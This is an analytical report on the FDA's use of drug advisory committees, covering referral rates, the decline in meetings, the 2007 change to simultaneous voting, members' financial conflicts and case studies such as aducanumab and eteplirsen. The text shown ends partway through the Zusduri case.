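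No study appears to have made this comparison. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) screened more than 10,000 records for *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* and found 15 empirical studies of what besides trial data affects the FDA's approvals. Several measured agreement with committees, but only one was designed to estimate the influence of the votes. According to the review's summaries, none used staff views recorded beforehand.

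The exception is *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011), which covers drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006. The larger the share of committee members who voted for a product, the more likely the FDA was to approve it and the sooner it did so. The study controls for the drug's novelty, its eligibility for faster review, media attention, the presence of interest groups and the presidential administration, but not for how convincing the trials were. Excellent trial results tend to lead to both a favorable vote and approval, so the estimated effect of the vote probably includes some of the effect of the evidence.

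Researchers could better estimate the influence of a committee's vote by using documents that already exist. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, used the staff reviews that the FDA publishes after an approval to study internal disagreement over new drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. Those reviews are less useful for measuring a vote's influence, because they cover only approved drugs and a reviewer who signs after the meeting may already have taken the vote into account. The briefing documents would be better, because the FDA publishes them before the committee votes, including for drugs it later refuses. A researcher could rate how favourable each briefing document is, then compare the FDA's decisions on drugs with the same rating but different votes.

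Close votes offer another way to test whether a committee's vote influences the FDA's decision. Whether a drug wins 7–6 or loses 6–7 may depend on which members could attend that day, so drugs that narrowly win and drugs that narrowly lose should be similar. If the FDA approved the narrow winners much more often, that would suggest that the majority itself influences the decision. Forrest and colleagues call for quasi-experimental work of this general kind, which looks for situations that resemble random assignment. However, the method would miss any influence from the discussion, because an official who listens to the arguments and ignores the tally would treat 7–6 and 6–7 alike.

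For now, the best evidence that advice sometimes changes decisions is testimony. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that the FDA often asks committees to help settle disagreements among its own staff. In those cases, the staff have no settled view for the committee to echo. Robert Califf, who has led the agency twice, said that people inside the FDA find it extremely useful to hear from other experts before they decide. Both support the committee system, but Califf knew the process from the inside and sometimes went against committees as Commissioner.

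### Which drugs reach a committee

An agency that chooses which applications to refer to a committee can keep its agreement rate high by not asking for advice it expects to reject. Suppose an agency decides 50 applications a year, and would agree with the committee on 38 of the 40 straightforward ones but only five of the 10 contested ones. Its agreement rate would be 86% if it referred all 50, but 95% if it referred only the straightforward ones.

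| Applications the agency refers | Matches | Agreement rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 40 straightforward and all 10 contested | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| 20 straightforward and 2 contested | 20 of 22 | 91% |
| 20 straightforward and none contested | 19 of 20 | 95% |

The agency holds the same opinions in every row. In the last row, it decides all ten contested applications without outside advice, and its agreement rate is the highest of the three.

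Referral can also bias the agreement rate downwards, because the FDA tends to send committees its harder cases and would presumably agree with outside experts more often on the rest. Lavertu and Weimer found that the agency tended to consult committees when drugs were novel or politically sensitive and when its in-house capacity was limited, although they had referral data only for products that won approval. Forrest and colleagues suggest that selective use of committees may instead bias the rate upwards, making the observed agreement "partly artifactual". The direction of the bias depends on which drugs the FDA does not refer, and its referral practice has changed a great deal.

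#### New drugs approved from 2010 to 2021

The fullest record of referral comes from *Unwanted Advice?*, which Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Aaron Kesselheim published in Health Affairs in 2022. They identified all 482 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in those 12 years and checked whether a committee had reviewed each one before approval. A committee had reviewed 114 of them, or 24% (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). Daval and Kesselheim give the yearly figures.

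| Year | New drugs approved | Reviewed by a committee first | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| 2011 | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 2012 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 2013 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 2014 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 2015 | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| 2016 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 2017 | 46 | 4 | 9% |
| 2018 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| 2019 | 48 | 6 | 13% |
| 2020 | 53 | 4 | 8% |
| 2021 | 50 | 3 | 6% |

Most of the decline came in two drops, in 2012 and 2017. A shortage of drugs to refer does not explain it, because the number of drugs that committees reviewed fell by three-quarters between 2010 and 2021 while approvals more than doubled. COVID-19 cannot be the main cause, because the share reviewed was already down to 13% in 2019.

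The starting point was unusually high, though. Daval and Kesselheim cite earlier studies in which committees reviewed 44% of the drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1985 and 2006, but only 24% of those approved between 2000 and mid-2006. The refer-or-explain rule for such drugs dates from 2007 and may have contributed to the high shares of 2010 and 2011, but any such effect did not last. The FDA often explains in a single sentence why it did not refer a drug to a committee. When it granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in January 2023, it wrote that the drug "did not raise new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues" for its class. Doctors were then arguing over whether the drug's modest benefit justified its risks. After public criticism, the FDA convened a committee in June 2023 before converting the approval to a full one.

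Of the 114 drugs that went to a committee and won approval, 104 had a positive vote and 10 a negative one. Advisers' most common objections to those 10 concerned safety and efficacy (six drugs) and weak evidence that improving a surrogate measure would lead to a clinical benefit (three). Daval and colleagues' later count of 20 approvals after a negative vote is larger partly because it includes new versions of old ingredients, such as extended-release hydrocodone.

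These figures allow a rough test of whether the FDA avoided referring drugs that its advisers would have opposed. If so, approvals over a negative vote should have become rarer among the drugs it did refer. Such approvals made up seven of 89 (8%) from 2010 to 2016 and three of 25 (12%) from 2017 to 2021. The agreement rate was also flat over the whole period. Neither result suggests that the FDA held back drugs its advisers would have opposed, but three cases are very few, and nobody knows how committees would have voted on the 231 drugs that the FDA approved without consulting them from 2017 to 2021.

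The study is also limited to drugs that won approval. Until recently, the FDA did not disclose that it had refused a drug, or even that a company had applied. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, writes in Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* that the notable exception was when an advisory committee met. Researchers therefore usually had no public record of a refusal if no committee had met.

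*Unwanted Advice?* calls for the FDA to publish criteria for referral so that the public can check individual decisions against them. The agency has had a list of "high priority" categories since 1979, but Daval and Kesselheim describe it as "functionally nonbinding" and say that the FDA doesn't generally refer to it when declining to hold a meeting. They suggest that Congress could require a committee for certain decisions, such as accelerated approvals.

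### How many meetings the FDA holds

Counts of meetings show the same decline, but they depend on how a meeting is defined and combine different kinds of meetings. Daval and colleagues counted the FDA's committees on human drugs and found 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 each in 2020 and 2021. They counted two drugs discussed on the same day as two meetings, and a 2021 event with votes on six accelerated approvals as six. If that event counted once, the total for 2021 would be 13. Meetings with no vote on a regulatory action also declined, from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, while those on approving new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to eight.

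Later counts of meetings cover all of the FDA's committees, including those on vaccines and medical devices. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) gives totals for 2023 to 2025. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Worst Pills, Best Pills News, 2025) gives the same total for 2024. Its total for 2025 is nearly the same if the two meetings still scheduled as of that November are included.

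| Period | Committees included | Meetings | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2012 | Human drugs | 50 | Daval and colleagues |
| 2021 | Human drugs | 18 | Daval and colleagues |
| 2023 | All | 29 | Lawrence |
| 2024 | All | 38 | Lawrence |
| 2025 | All | 14 | Lawrence |

The 2021 count of 18 meetings leaves out vaccines and devices, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2025 count of 14. For drugs alone, Kanter calculated that the number of meetings fell 72% between 2024 and 2025.

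There is direct evidence that the FDA withheld contested cases from its committees in 2025. Nicole Verdun, then its top regulator of cell and gene therapies, had scheduled a committee meeting on Capricor's Duchenne therapy. Vinay Prasad, Verdun's superior, cancelled it, and the FDA refused the therapy in July. That month the FDA also told another company, Sydnexis, to prepare for a September meeting on its treatment for short-sightedness in children. In August it said no meeting was necessary, and in October it refused the drug because the benefit was not "clinically meaningful". At least three companies told Lawrence that the FDA had told them to prepare for a meeting and then changed its mind. Because the committees never met on these products, the refusals don't appear in the 2025 agreement rate. If the committees had met and supported the products, the refusals would have counted as departures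 from the committees' advice.

### The dispute over holding them

In April 2025 the health department dismissed most of the staff who organised the meetings, which explains some of that year's fall. But senior officials also opposed the meetings in principle. In September George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that the meetings were a great deal of work for companies and the FDA, and that they had become redundant because the agency had begun publishing its complete response letters. Committees would still advise on general matters, such as which outcomes trials of Duchenne drugs should measure.

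Lurie replied that the letters and the meetings serve different purposes. The public can learn from a letter why the FDA refused a drug, whereas outsiders can comment at a meeting while the FDA can still change its mind. This seems right. The letters also don't cover approvals, where the committee's doubts may matter most. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, added that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA has thought of.

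The complaint about cost is stronger. Meetings take months to prepare, and Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, told Lawrence that companies themselves had called them expensive and slow. Yet several companies have publicly asked for one. Sydnexis said it had spent millions of dollars preparing for the meeting that the FDA then called off, which supports making referrals predictable at least as much as it supports holding fewer meetings.

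Nixon also objected that some members had financial conflicts of interest and had taken part under waivers. Daval and Kesselheim report that fewer than 1% of advisers needed a waiver between 2012 and 2018. Ties that created only the appearance of a conflict were more common. In March 2026, an FDA official speaking anonymously at a press conference went further, saying that the experts "do not do their homework".

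Marty Makary, the Commissioner at the time, had taken the other side before joining the FDA. In 2022 he called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency authorised COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. As Commissioner, he convened "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause. Worst Pills, Best Pills News objects that FDA leaders handpicked the members and that the panels bypassed the procedures for advisory committees. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, attended the hormone panel and said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment beforehand.

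Kanter suspects that officials retreated from committees to avoid answering to outside experts or the public. Changes of leadership explain at least part of the retreat. The drug centre had five directors in 2025, and officials told Lawrence that the first two supported committees, Tidmarsh opposed them, Pazdur supported them, and Tracy Beth Høeg was sceptical. If so, a drug's chance of going before a committee depended partly on who was director at the time. Three officials also said that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do.

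### The meetings of 2026

FDA advisory committees resumed work on drug applications on 30 April 2026 with two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca: camizestrant for breast cancer and Truqap, already on the market, for a form of prostate cancer. Before the meeting, the consultant Rob Albarano told BioSpace that it was a restart only "in a narrow sense". Albarano wanted to see regular meetings first, because the agency's leaders were still sceptical of committees and its pool of independent experts remained small.

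More meetings did follow, on Moderna's flu vaccine in June and on the peptides, Capricor's therapy and Replimune's melanoma drug in July. The last two were the kind of contested product that the FDA had kept away from committees in 2025.

The official tone has changed as well. On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new committee members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work. Sara Brenner has since replaced Kyle Diamantas, who launched the search, as acting Commissioner. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's second term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

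## What changes in panel rules reveal about the advice

Whether the FDA should follow its committees depends on how good their advice is. Agreement rates aren't enough to judge this, because the agency and its advisers can agree and both be wrong. But in 2007 the FDA changed the way its committees vote, and researchers have since compared the votes before and after the change, as well as the later records of the drugs.

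### From voting in turn to voting at once

Before the change, members voted aloud one after another. The chair called on someone to start, and each member announced a vote and explained it before the next one voted. Going first could be uncomfortable. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first doctor to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (transcript quoted in Newham and Midjord, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, 2021).

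The FDA's draft guidance *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007) explains why the agency wanted a uniform procedure. Members who vote late may follow earlier votes without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks made during the vote could also sway the remaining members or change how they understood the question. The agency decided against a secret ballot because the public should know each expert's opinion. Members now press a button at the same time and explain their votes after the count.

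Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, two business-school researchers, studied the effects in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (*Management Science*). They collected the transcripts and minutes of 563 meetings on particular drugs and devices, held from 1999 to 2016, at which members voted on 1,091 questions. According to the transcripts, the switch took place on 1 August 2007. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the switch and about 26% were afterwards. Adjusting for the kind of product, the questions, the length of the meeting and the make-up of the committee gives a smaller estimated drop, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

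The discussions also became broader. Chan and Markou used software that represents each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, placing words of similar meaning close together. A meeting confined to the trial statistics gives a compact cloud of points, while one that also covers dosing and patients' daily lives gives a larger one. They measured the cloud's size by the logarithm of its generalised variance, which extends variance to many dimensions. After the switch, the variance along each dimension was about 3.3% higher on average. It fell slightly along the five main dimensions, which account for about 30% of the total, and rose slightly along almost all the others. This suggests that members spent no more effort on the main themes but raised more side issues.

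Members also did more to seek out each other's views. The share of questions that named a committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Chan and Markou's explanation is that members who will hear colleagues vote and give their reasons can stay quiet beforehand, whereas members who all vote at once have only the discussion to find out what the others know.

### Copying or broader discussion

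The fall in unanimity could have come from either change: members could no longer copy earlier votes, and they heard more reasons to disagree. Chan and Markou tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. They first estimated how much the switch broadened discussion (3.287 on their scale). They then estimated how much each unit of breadth lowered the log-odds of a unanimous vote (0.083). Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that passed through discussion, 0.273. The remaining effect of the switch was 0.247, so the share due to discussion is:

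0.273 / (0.273 + 0.247) = 52.5%

The remaining 47.5% includes copying and anything else about the switch that affected unanimity. It is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its 95% confidence interval is wide enough that copying could have mattered more than discussion. The analysis also depends on nothing else causing both broad discussion and disagreement. A drug with ambiguous trial results might lead to both under any voting rule, and the study's controls can only partly account for that.

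Newham and Midjord looked for copying directly, using the order of the votes. They studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014, and found a similar fall in unanimity, from 48% to 29%. In their model, all members start with the same estimate of the chance that "yes" is the right answer. Each then forms a private reading of the evidence, and this reading is wrong about 20% of the time. Members vote yes if they think the chance that "yes" is right exceeds their standard of proof, which averages 58%. Some rely only on their own reading, while others also consider the votes they have already heard.

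A simplified example shows how a member can end up voting against their own reading. Suppose that "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and that the first two members vote yes, but the third member's reading points to no. Because readings are right four times as often as they are wrong, each yes vote multiplies the odds by four and the third member's own reading divides them by four:

1 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, or an 80% chance that "yes" is right

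The third member votes yes because 80% exceeds the standard of proof. The vote is 3–0, although one of the three experts thought the evidence favored a no.

Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the members were willing to be swayed like this, but that only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, because the earlier votes and the member's own reading usually pointed the same way. Even so, copying made unanimous votes much more common in their simulations. For a drug that starts with an 80% chance of deserving a yes, 43% of votes were unanimous when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted at once. That 14-percentage-point gap is most of the 19-point fall in the real votes.

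The two studies therefore differ on how much of the change came from copying. Newham and Midjord's model has no discussion stage, so they could not use it to attribute any of the change to broader discussion. Chan and Markou did not use the order of the votes, which is the best evidence of copying because a good discussion would influence early and late voters alike. Both effects probably occurred, but neither study can show how much each contributed.

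*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of the committee on circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether the committee voted in turn or simultaneously, which seems to contradict herding. But the study covered only votes that had a minority, so it left out the unanimous ones, where copying would have been most complete. It also shows that at least one committee sometimes voted simultaneously before 2007, which slightly weakens the comparison between the two periods.

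### Whether the recommendations improved

Chan and Markou tested whether the advice became more accurate by following 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as mistaken if the maker later withdrew or discontinued the drug because of safety or efficacy, or if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

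| Event after approval | Before the switch | After the switch | Hazard ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | 0.25 |
| New boxed warning, if approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 0.06 |
| Stronger boxed warning, if approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 4.70 |

The hazard ratios adjust for the older drugs' longer time on the market, and a ratio below 1 means the event became rarer. Only the result for new boxed warnings is statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.45, and even the upper end would mean that the rate more than halved. The ratio for stronger warnings is above 1, but it is too imprecise to show whether they became more or less common.

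The evidence on withdrawals is also thin, since only 11 drugs were withdrawn. A gap as large as that between 8.6% and 3.4% would arise by chance more than one time in ten. In *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, published by Emory's Goizueta Business School, Chan cites these percentages to argue that simultaneous decisions are "more than twice as effective", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

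The result for boxed warnings may be largely a matter of timing. Before the switch, 27 of the 70 drugs (39%) had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. When warnings added later are included, the shares are nearly the same, at 41 of 70 (59%) before the switch and 83 of 145 (57%) after it.

Earlier warnings are good for patients, and broader discussion may have contributed to them by alerting the FDA to more risks. But the FDA decides which drugs need a boxed warning, and it may have become quicker to require them for reasons unrelated to the discussion. A later warning also doesn't prove that the committee was wrong to recommend a drug that then stayed on sale. Withdrawals are a better test of whether the committee was wrong, but the improvement in withdrawals is uncertain.

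A similar pattern appears when the FDA's own reviewers disagree. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. Drugs that reviewers had disagreed about were more likely to have a boxed warning at approval (47.7% against 31.1%) and less likely to need a safety action later (38.1% against 62.1%). The researchers suggest that disagreement leads the agency to act on risks sooner. If so, the split votes that became more common after 2007 may have been useful to the FDA even when they didn't change the recommendation.

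#### What else changed in 2007

The committees switched at the same time, so Chan and Markou had no comparison group that kept the old rule. Their design therefore cannot rule out the effects of other changes from around that time. A 2007 law capped the number of committee members with financial conflicts of interest, and Congress removed the caps in 2012, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The refer-or-explain rule for drugs with new active ingredients also dates from 2007.

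The mix of drugs may also have changed. The committees in the sample evaluated 116 new drugs in the eight and a half years before the switch and 215 in the nine and a half years after it. If the additional drugs were safer on average, fewer withdrawals would have followed even without better advice.

Chan and Markou's results held when they controlled for the value of members' financial conflicts, looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, or compared meetings led by the same chair. The results also held for committees on which at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after the switch. This makes gradual trends and changes of membership less likely explanations. A sudden change at the FDA in the same year would be harder to rule out. Greater caution among the advisers is an unlikely explanation, though, because committees recommended 67% of the new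 drugs before the switch and 72% after it.

#### Estimating accuracy from the discussion

In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) estimated the committees' accuracy from transcripts from 2007 to 2020, without tracking how the products later performed. They trained software to rate whether each answer from the company or the FDA's staff favoured approval, then fitted a model in which members revise their beliefs after each answer and vote once enough of them want to stop. The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees but below 50% for four.

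Those four did very well at one half of the task, such as approving good products, and badly at the other. In the model, their low scores come almost entirely from how members weigh a wrong approval against a wrong refusal, and very little from poorer information. The model also predicts that shortening the discussion would usually make recommendations much less accurate, which fits Chan and Markou's view of why discussion matters. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, because the "correct" answer is estimated, not taken from the product's actual record.

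### Temporary and permanent members

The FDA can also change the advice it gets by changing who votes. In the meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied, the majority vote of the temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance.

The temporary members alone matched the FDA's action in 12 of the 88 meetings, and the permanent members alone did so in six. Seven of the 12 were approvals that the permanent members had opposed. When the temporary members' recommendation differed from the FDA's action, it usually favoured putting the product on the market or keeping it there (9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for the permanent members). Chaudhry and colleagues found this difference in pattern statistically significant, but it is based on very few meetings.

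Temporary members agree with the FDA more often, but Newham and Midjord estimated that regular members read the evidence more accurately on average. They also estimated that temporary members were more easily swayed when voting in turn (55% were open to herding, against 38% of regular members), and suggest that experience of meetings makes people harder to influence. But their measure of accuracy depends partly on how often someone votes with the majority, so a member who was right when the others were wrong would look inaccurate.

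### Members' financial ties

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined whether members vote in line with their financial interests. The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter used logit models to estimate how the odds of a vote for the company seeking approval (the sponsor) vary with a member's financial ties, holding other measured factors constant.

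| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

Each group is compared with members who had no such ties. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise it to 69%, and one of 4.97 would raise it to 88%. Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor and that ties to several companies are not. The estimate for advisory boards is large, but the contrast between the first two rows is less certain, because the p-values imply wide margins of error and the two true odds ratios could easily be the same.

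These figures also don't show that the money changed anyone's vote. Companies may recruit advisers who already think well of their products, and those advisers may know more about the drugs. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one.

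Cooper and Golec also studied an act of Congress that effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest. The committees' average expertise fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval. If the excluded members had been biased towards companies, one would expect approval votes to become less likely. Removing a possible source of bias can therefore make the advice worse in other ways.

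An earlier comparison by the same researchers used the FDA's decisions as a benchmark. They reasoned that if conflicts of interest led committees to support bad drugs, those committees would support many more drugs than the FDA approved. According to RAPS, committees with conflicted members supported 70.0% of drugs and the FDA approved 75.2%. The figures for the other committees were 69.1% and 71.1%. This is weak evidence of impartiality, because the result would be the same if the FDA had followed biased advice.

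*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, also found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect votes. The evidence was much more consistent for people who speak in the public part of a meeting. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

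Most of this research concerns members' personal finances, but some members have less direct ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund, and at 11% the sponsor was one of the funders. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. One or two representatives could change the outcome mainly when the vote is close.

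### The errors that stay hidden

The best test of whether the FDA should follow its committees would compare how drugs turned out when it followed their advice and when it didn't. Chan and Markou could not do this because they tracked only drugs that both the committee and the FDA had supported. Their measure of accuracy excludes the other 116 of the 331 new drugs in their sample, which the committee opposed or the FDA refused.

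Even with a complete comparison, a difference would be hard to detect, because only 20 new drugs in Daval and colleagues' count were approved after a negative vote. About 5% of approved drugs in the Management Science sample were later withdrawn, and at that rate there would be about one withdrawal among the 20.

A broader measure of safety problems would help only a little. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that 71 of the 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 (32%) later had a major safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety announcement. If 32% were the true rate for drugs with a positive vote, and half of the 20 drugs with a negative vote had such a problem, the difference still would not be statistically significant.

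The comparison is harder still because many of the approvals that Daval and colleagues recorded as following a negative vote came late and probably rested on new evidence. Even if such a drug proved safe, the committee might have been right to oppose it on the evidence it had.

Wrong refusals are harder to detect than wrong approvals. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, patients take it and some of the harm eventually becomes known. If it refuses a good drug, patients are harmed by going without it, but nobody can observe how they would have fared with it. A later approval provides partial evidence of this harm, since a drug that succeeds in a second trial might have helped patients in the meantime. There is no such evidence if the maker gives up after the refusal.

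This imbalance may also affect how members vote. Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer, in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, modelled experts who lose esteem if they vote for a drug that proves fatal to some users. In their model, if the evidence can never be conclusive, even a slight fear of blame leads a very large committee to reject the drug almost every time, because a single vote rarely changes the result but still exposes the voter to blame. FDA committees are far from this extreme. They typically have about 15 voting members and support around 70% of new drugs. But milder caution would be hard to detect from withdrawals and boxed warnings, because a committee that rejected some good drugs along with the bad ones would have fewer visible failures and look more accurate.

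## What happened when the FDA went against its advisers

Unlike counts of votes and decisions, records of individual cases show why the FDA departed from a recommendation and what happened afterwards, though some are more complete than others. The fullest record concerns aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, because congressional investigators obtained internal FDA and Biogen documents that are not normally made public.

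### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain. Biogen tested it in two trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted they would fail. But the full data, including results that arrived too late for that analysis, showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had done no better than those on placebo. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling visible on scans, mostly without symptoms.

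On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on neurological drugs whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug works. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document that presented the drug favourably, but the FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed, and the committee sided with the reviewer. This counts against the idea that committees merely repeat the agency's view.

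The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, without waiting for another trial. It had considered aducanumab for ordinary approval for about nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after a review of about three weeks. Under that legal standard, it had to find only that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, not that the drug did help them. The committee had not voted on whether clearing amyloid was likely to help. Its closest vote was on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease. Five members voted yes and six were uncertain. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a trial to confirm the benefit.

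The FDA's theory has more support now than it did in 2021, because two later antibodies that clear amyloid, Leqembi and Kisunla, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. The FDA did not have those results when it approved aducanumab, and they don't show that aducanumab itself works.

#### Resignations and inquiries

Three members of the committee resigned after the approval, according to Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote both the 2010–2021 vote count, with Daval and colleagues, and the proposal for "confirmable" questions. Anyone can check the counts against public records, but his resignation is relevant when weighing the proposals.

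Two official inquiries followed. The first to report was an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), the committees' staff report, found that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, including at least 40 meetings of a joint working group. Public Citizen, a critic of the approval, highlighted this finding. The House staff concluded that the two sides had "inappropriately collaborated" on the briefing document (Medical Xpress, 2022). They also found that Biogen had estimated peak revenue from the drug at $18 billion a year.

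The FDA's internal review had called the extent of the collaboration "atypical". According to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022), the agency maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, but it had already begun to carry out the House staff's recommendations. Frequent contact with a company is part of the FDA's job, and 115 contacts don't prove that anyone gave way to Biogen. The joint document is harder to defend because the committee needed the agency's independent reading of the trials.

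The health department's inspector general opened the other inquiry in August 2021. RAPS reported that the stated reasons included the committee's vote and allegations of scientific disputes inside the FDA and an overly close relationship with industry. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covers the inquiry's results for 24 drugs with accelerated approval. The inspector general had concerns about three of them, which BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* names as aducanumab, the Duchenne drug eteplirsen and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisers or both. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it had also considered analyses that were not in the companies' original plans.

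#### The fate of the drug

Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, attributed about half of the 2022 increase in its outpatient premium to the drug's possible cost. In April 2022, Medicare decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, even though the FDA had approved it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* links the approval and launch to insurers' refusal to cover the drug and to the resignation of Biogen's chief executive.

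Biogen withdrew aducanumab in January 2024, when alternatives were available, according to AJMC (2025), a managed care journal. The company also ended the trial that was supposed to confirm the drug's benefit, so it will probably never be clear whether the committee or the FDA was right.

### Eteplirsen and selinexor

The FDA approved eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in September 2016. Five months earlier, its advisory committee had voted 8–5 that Sarepta had not shown a large enough effect on dystrophin, the muscle protein that Duchenne patients lack. After the vote, the FDA asked Sarepta to measure dystrophin in muscle samples from another trial, and the average level had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal.

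Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, judged that this increase was reasonably likely to help patients, which was enough for accelerated approval. Ellis Unger, who led the office that had reviewed the drug, thought the increase was far too small and appealed to Robert Califf, then the Commissioner.

 

Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. The new measurements were relevant to the question the committee had answered, but Woodcock and Unger drew opposite conclusions from them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, critics pointed to eteplirsen years later, when FDA leaders approved Elevidys, another Sarepta drug for Duchenne, over the objections of scientific staff.

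In February 2019, an FDA advisory committee voted 8–5 that the agency should wait for the results of a randomised trial before deciding whether to approve selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 3 July, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial. According to MedCity News, a committee member complained that the FDA should have waited until the new data were public, and also wanted stronger warnings about side effects.

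The full trial succeeded in 2020, and the FDA then approved selinexor for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. That outcome supports the FDA's decision, but it doesn't make the committee's advice unreasonable. Its members had not seen the early data, and outsiders could not check how far those data justified going ahead.

### Zusduri, Blenrep and camizestrant

Zusduri is UroGen's treatment for a form of bladder cancer that tends to return. In May 2025 the committee voted 5–4 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In the main trial, 78% of patients had no detectable tumour after three months, but there was no control group, so members could not tell how the drug compared with the usual surgery. The FDA approved Zusduri three weeks later based on the same trial.

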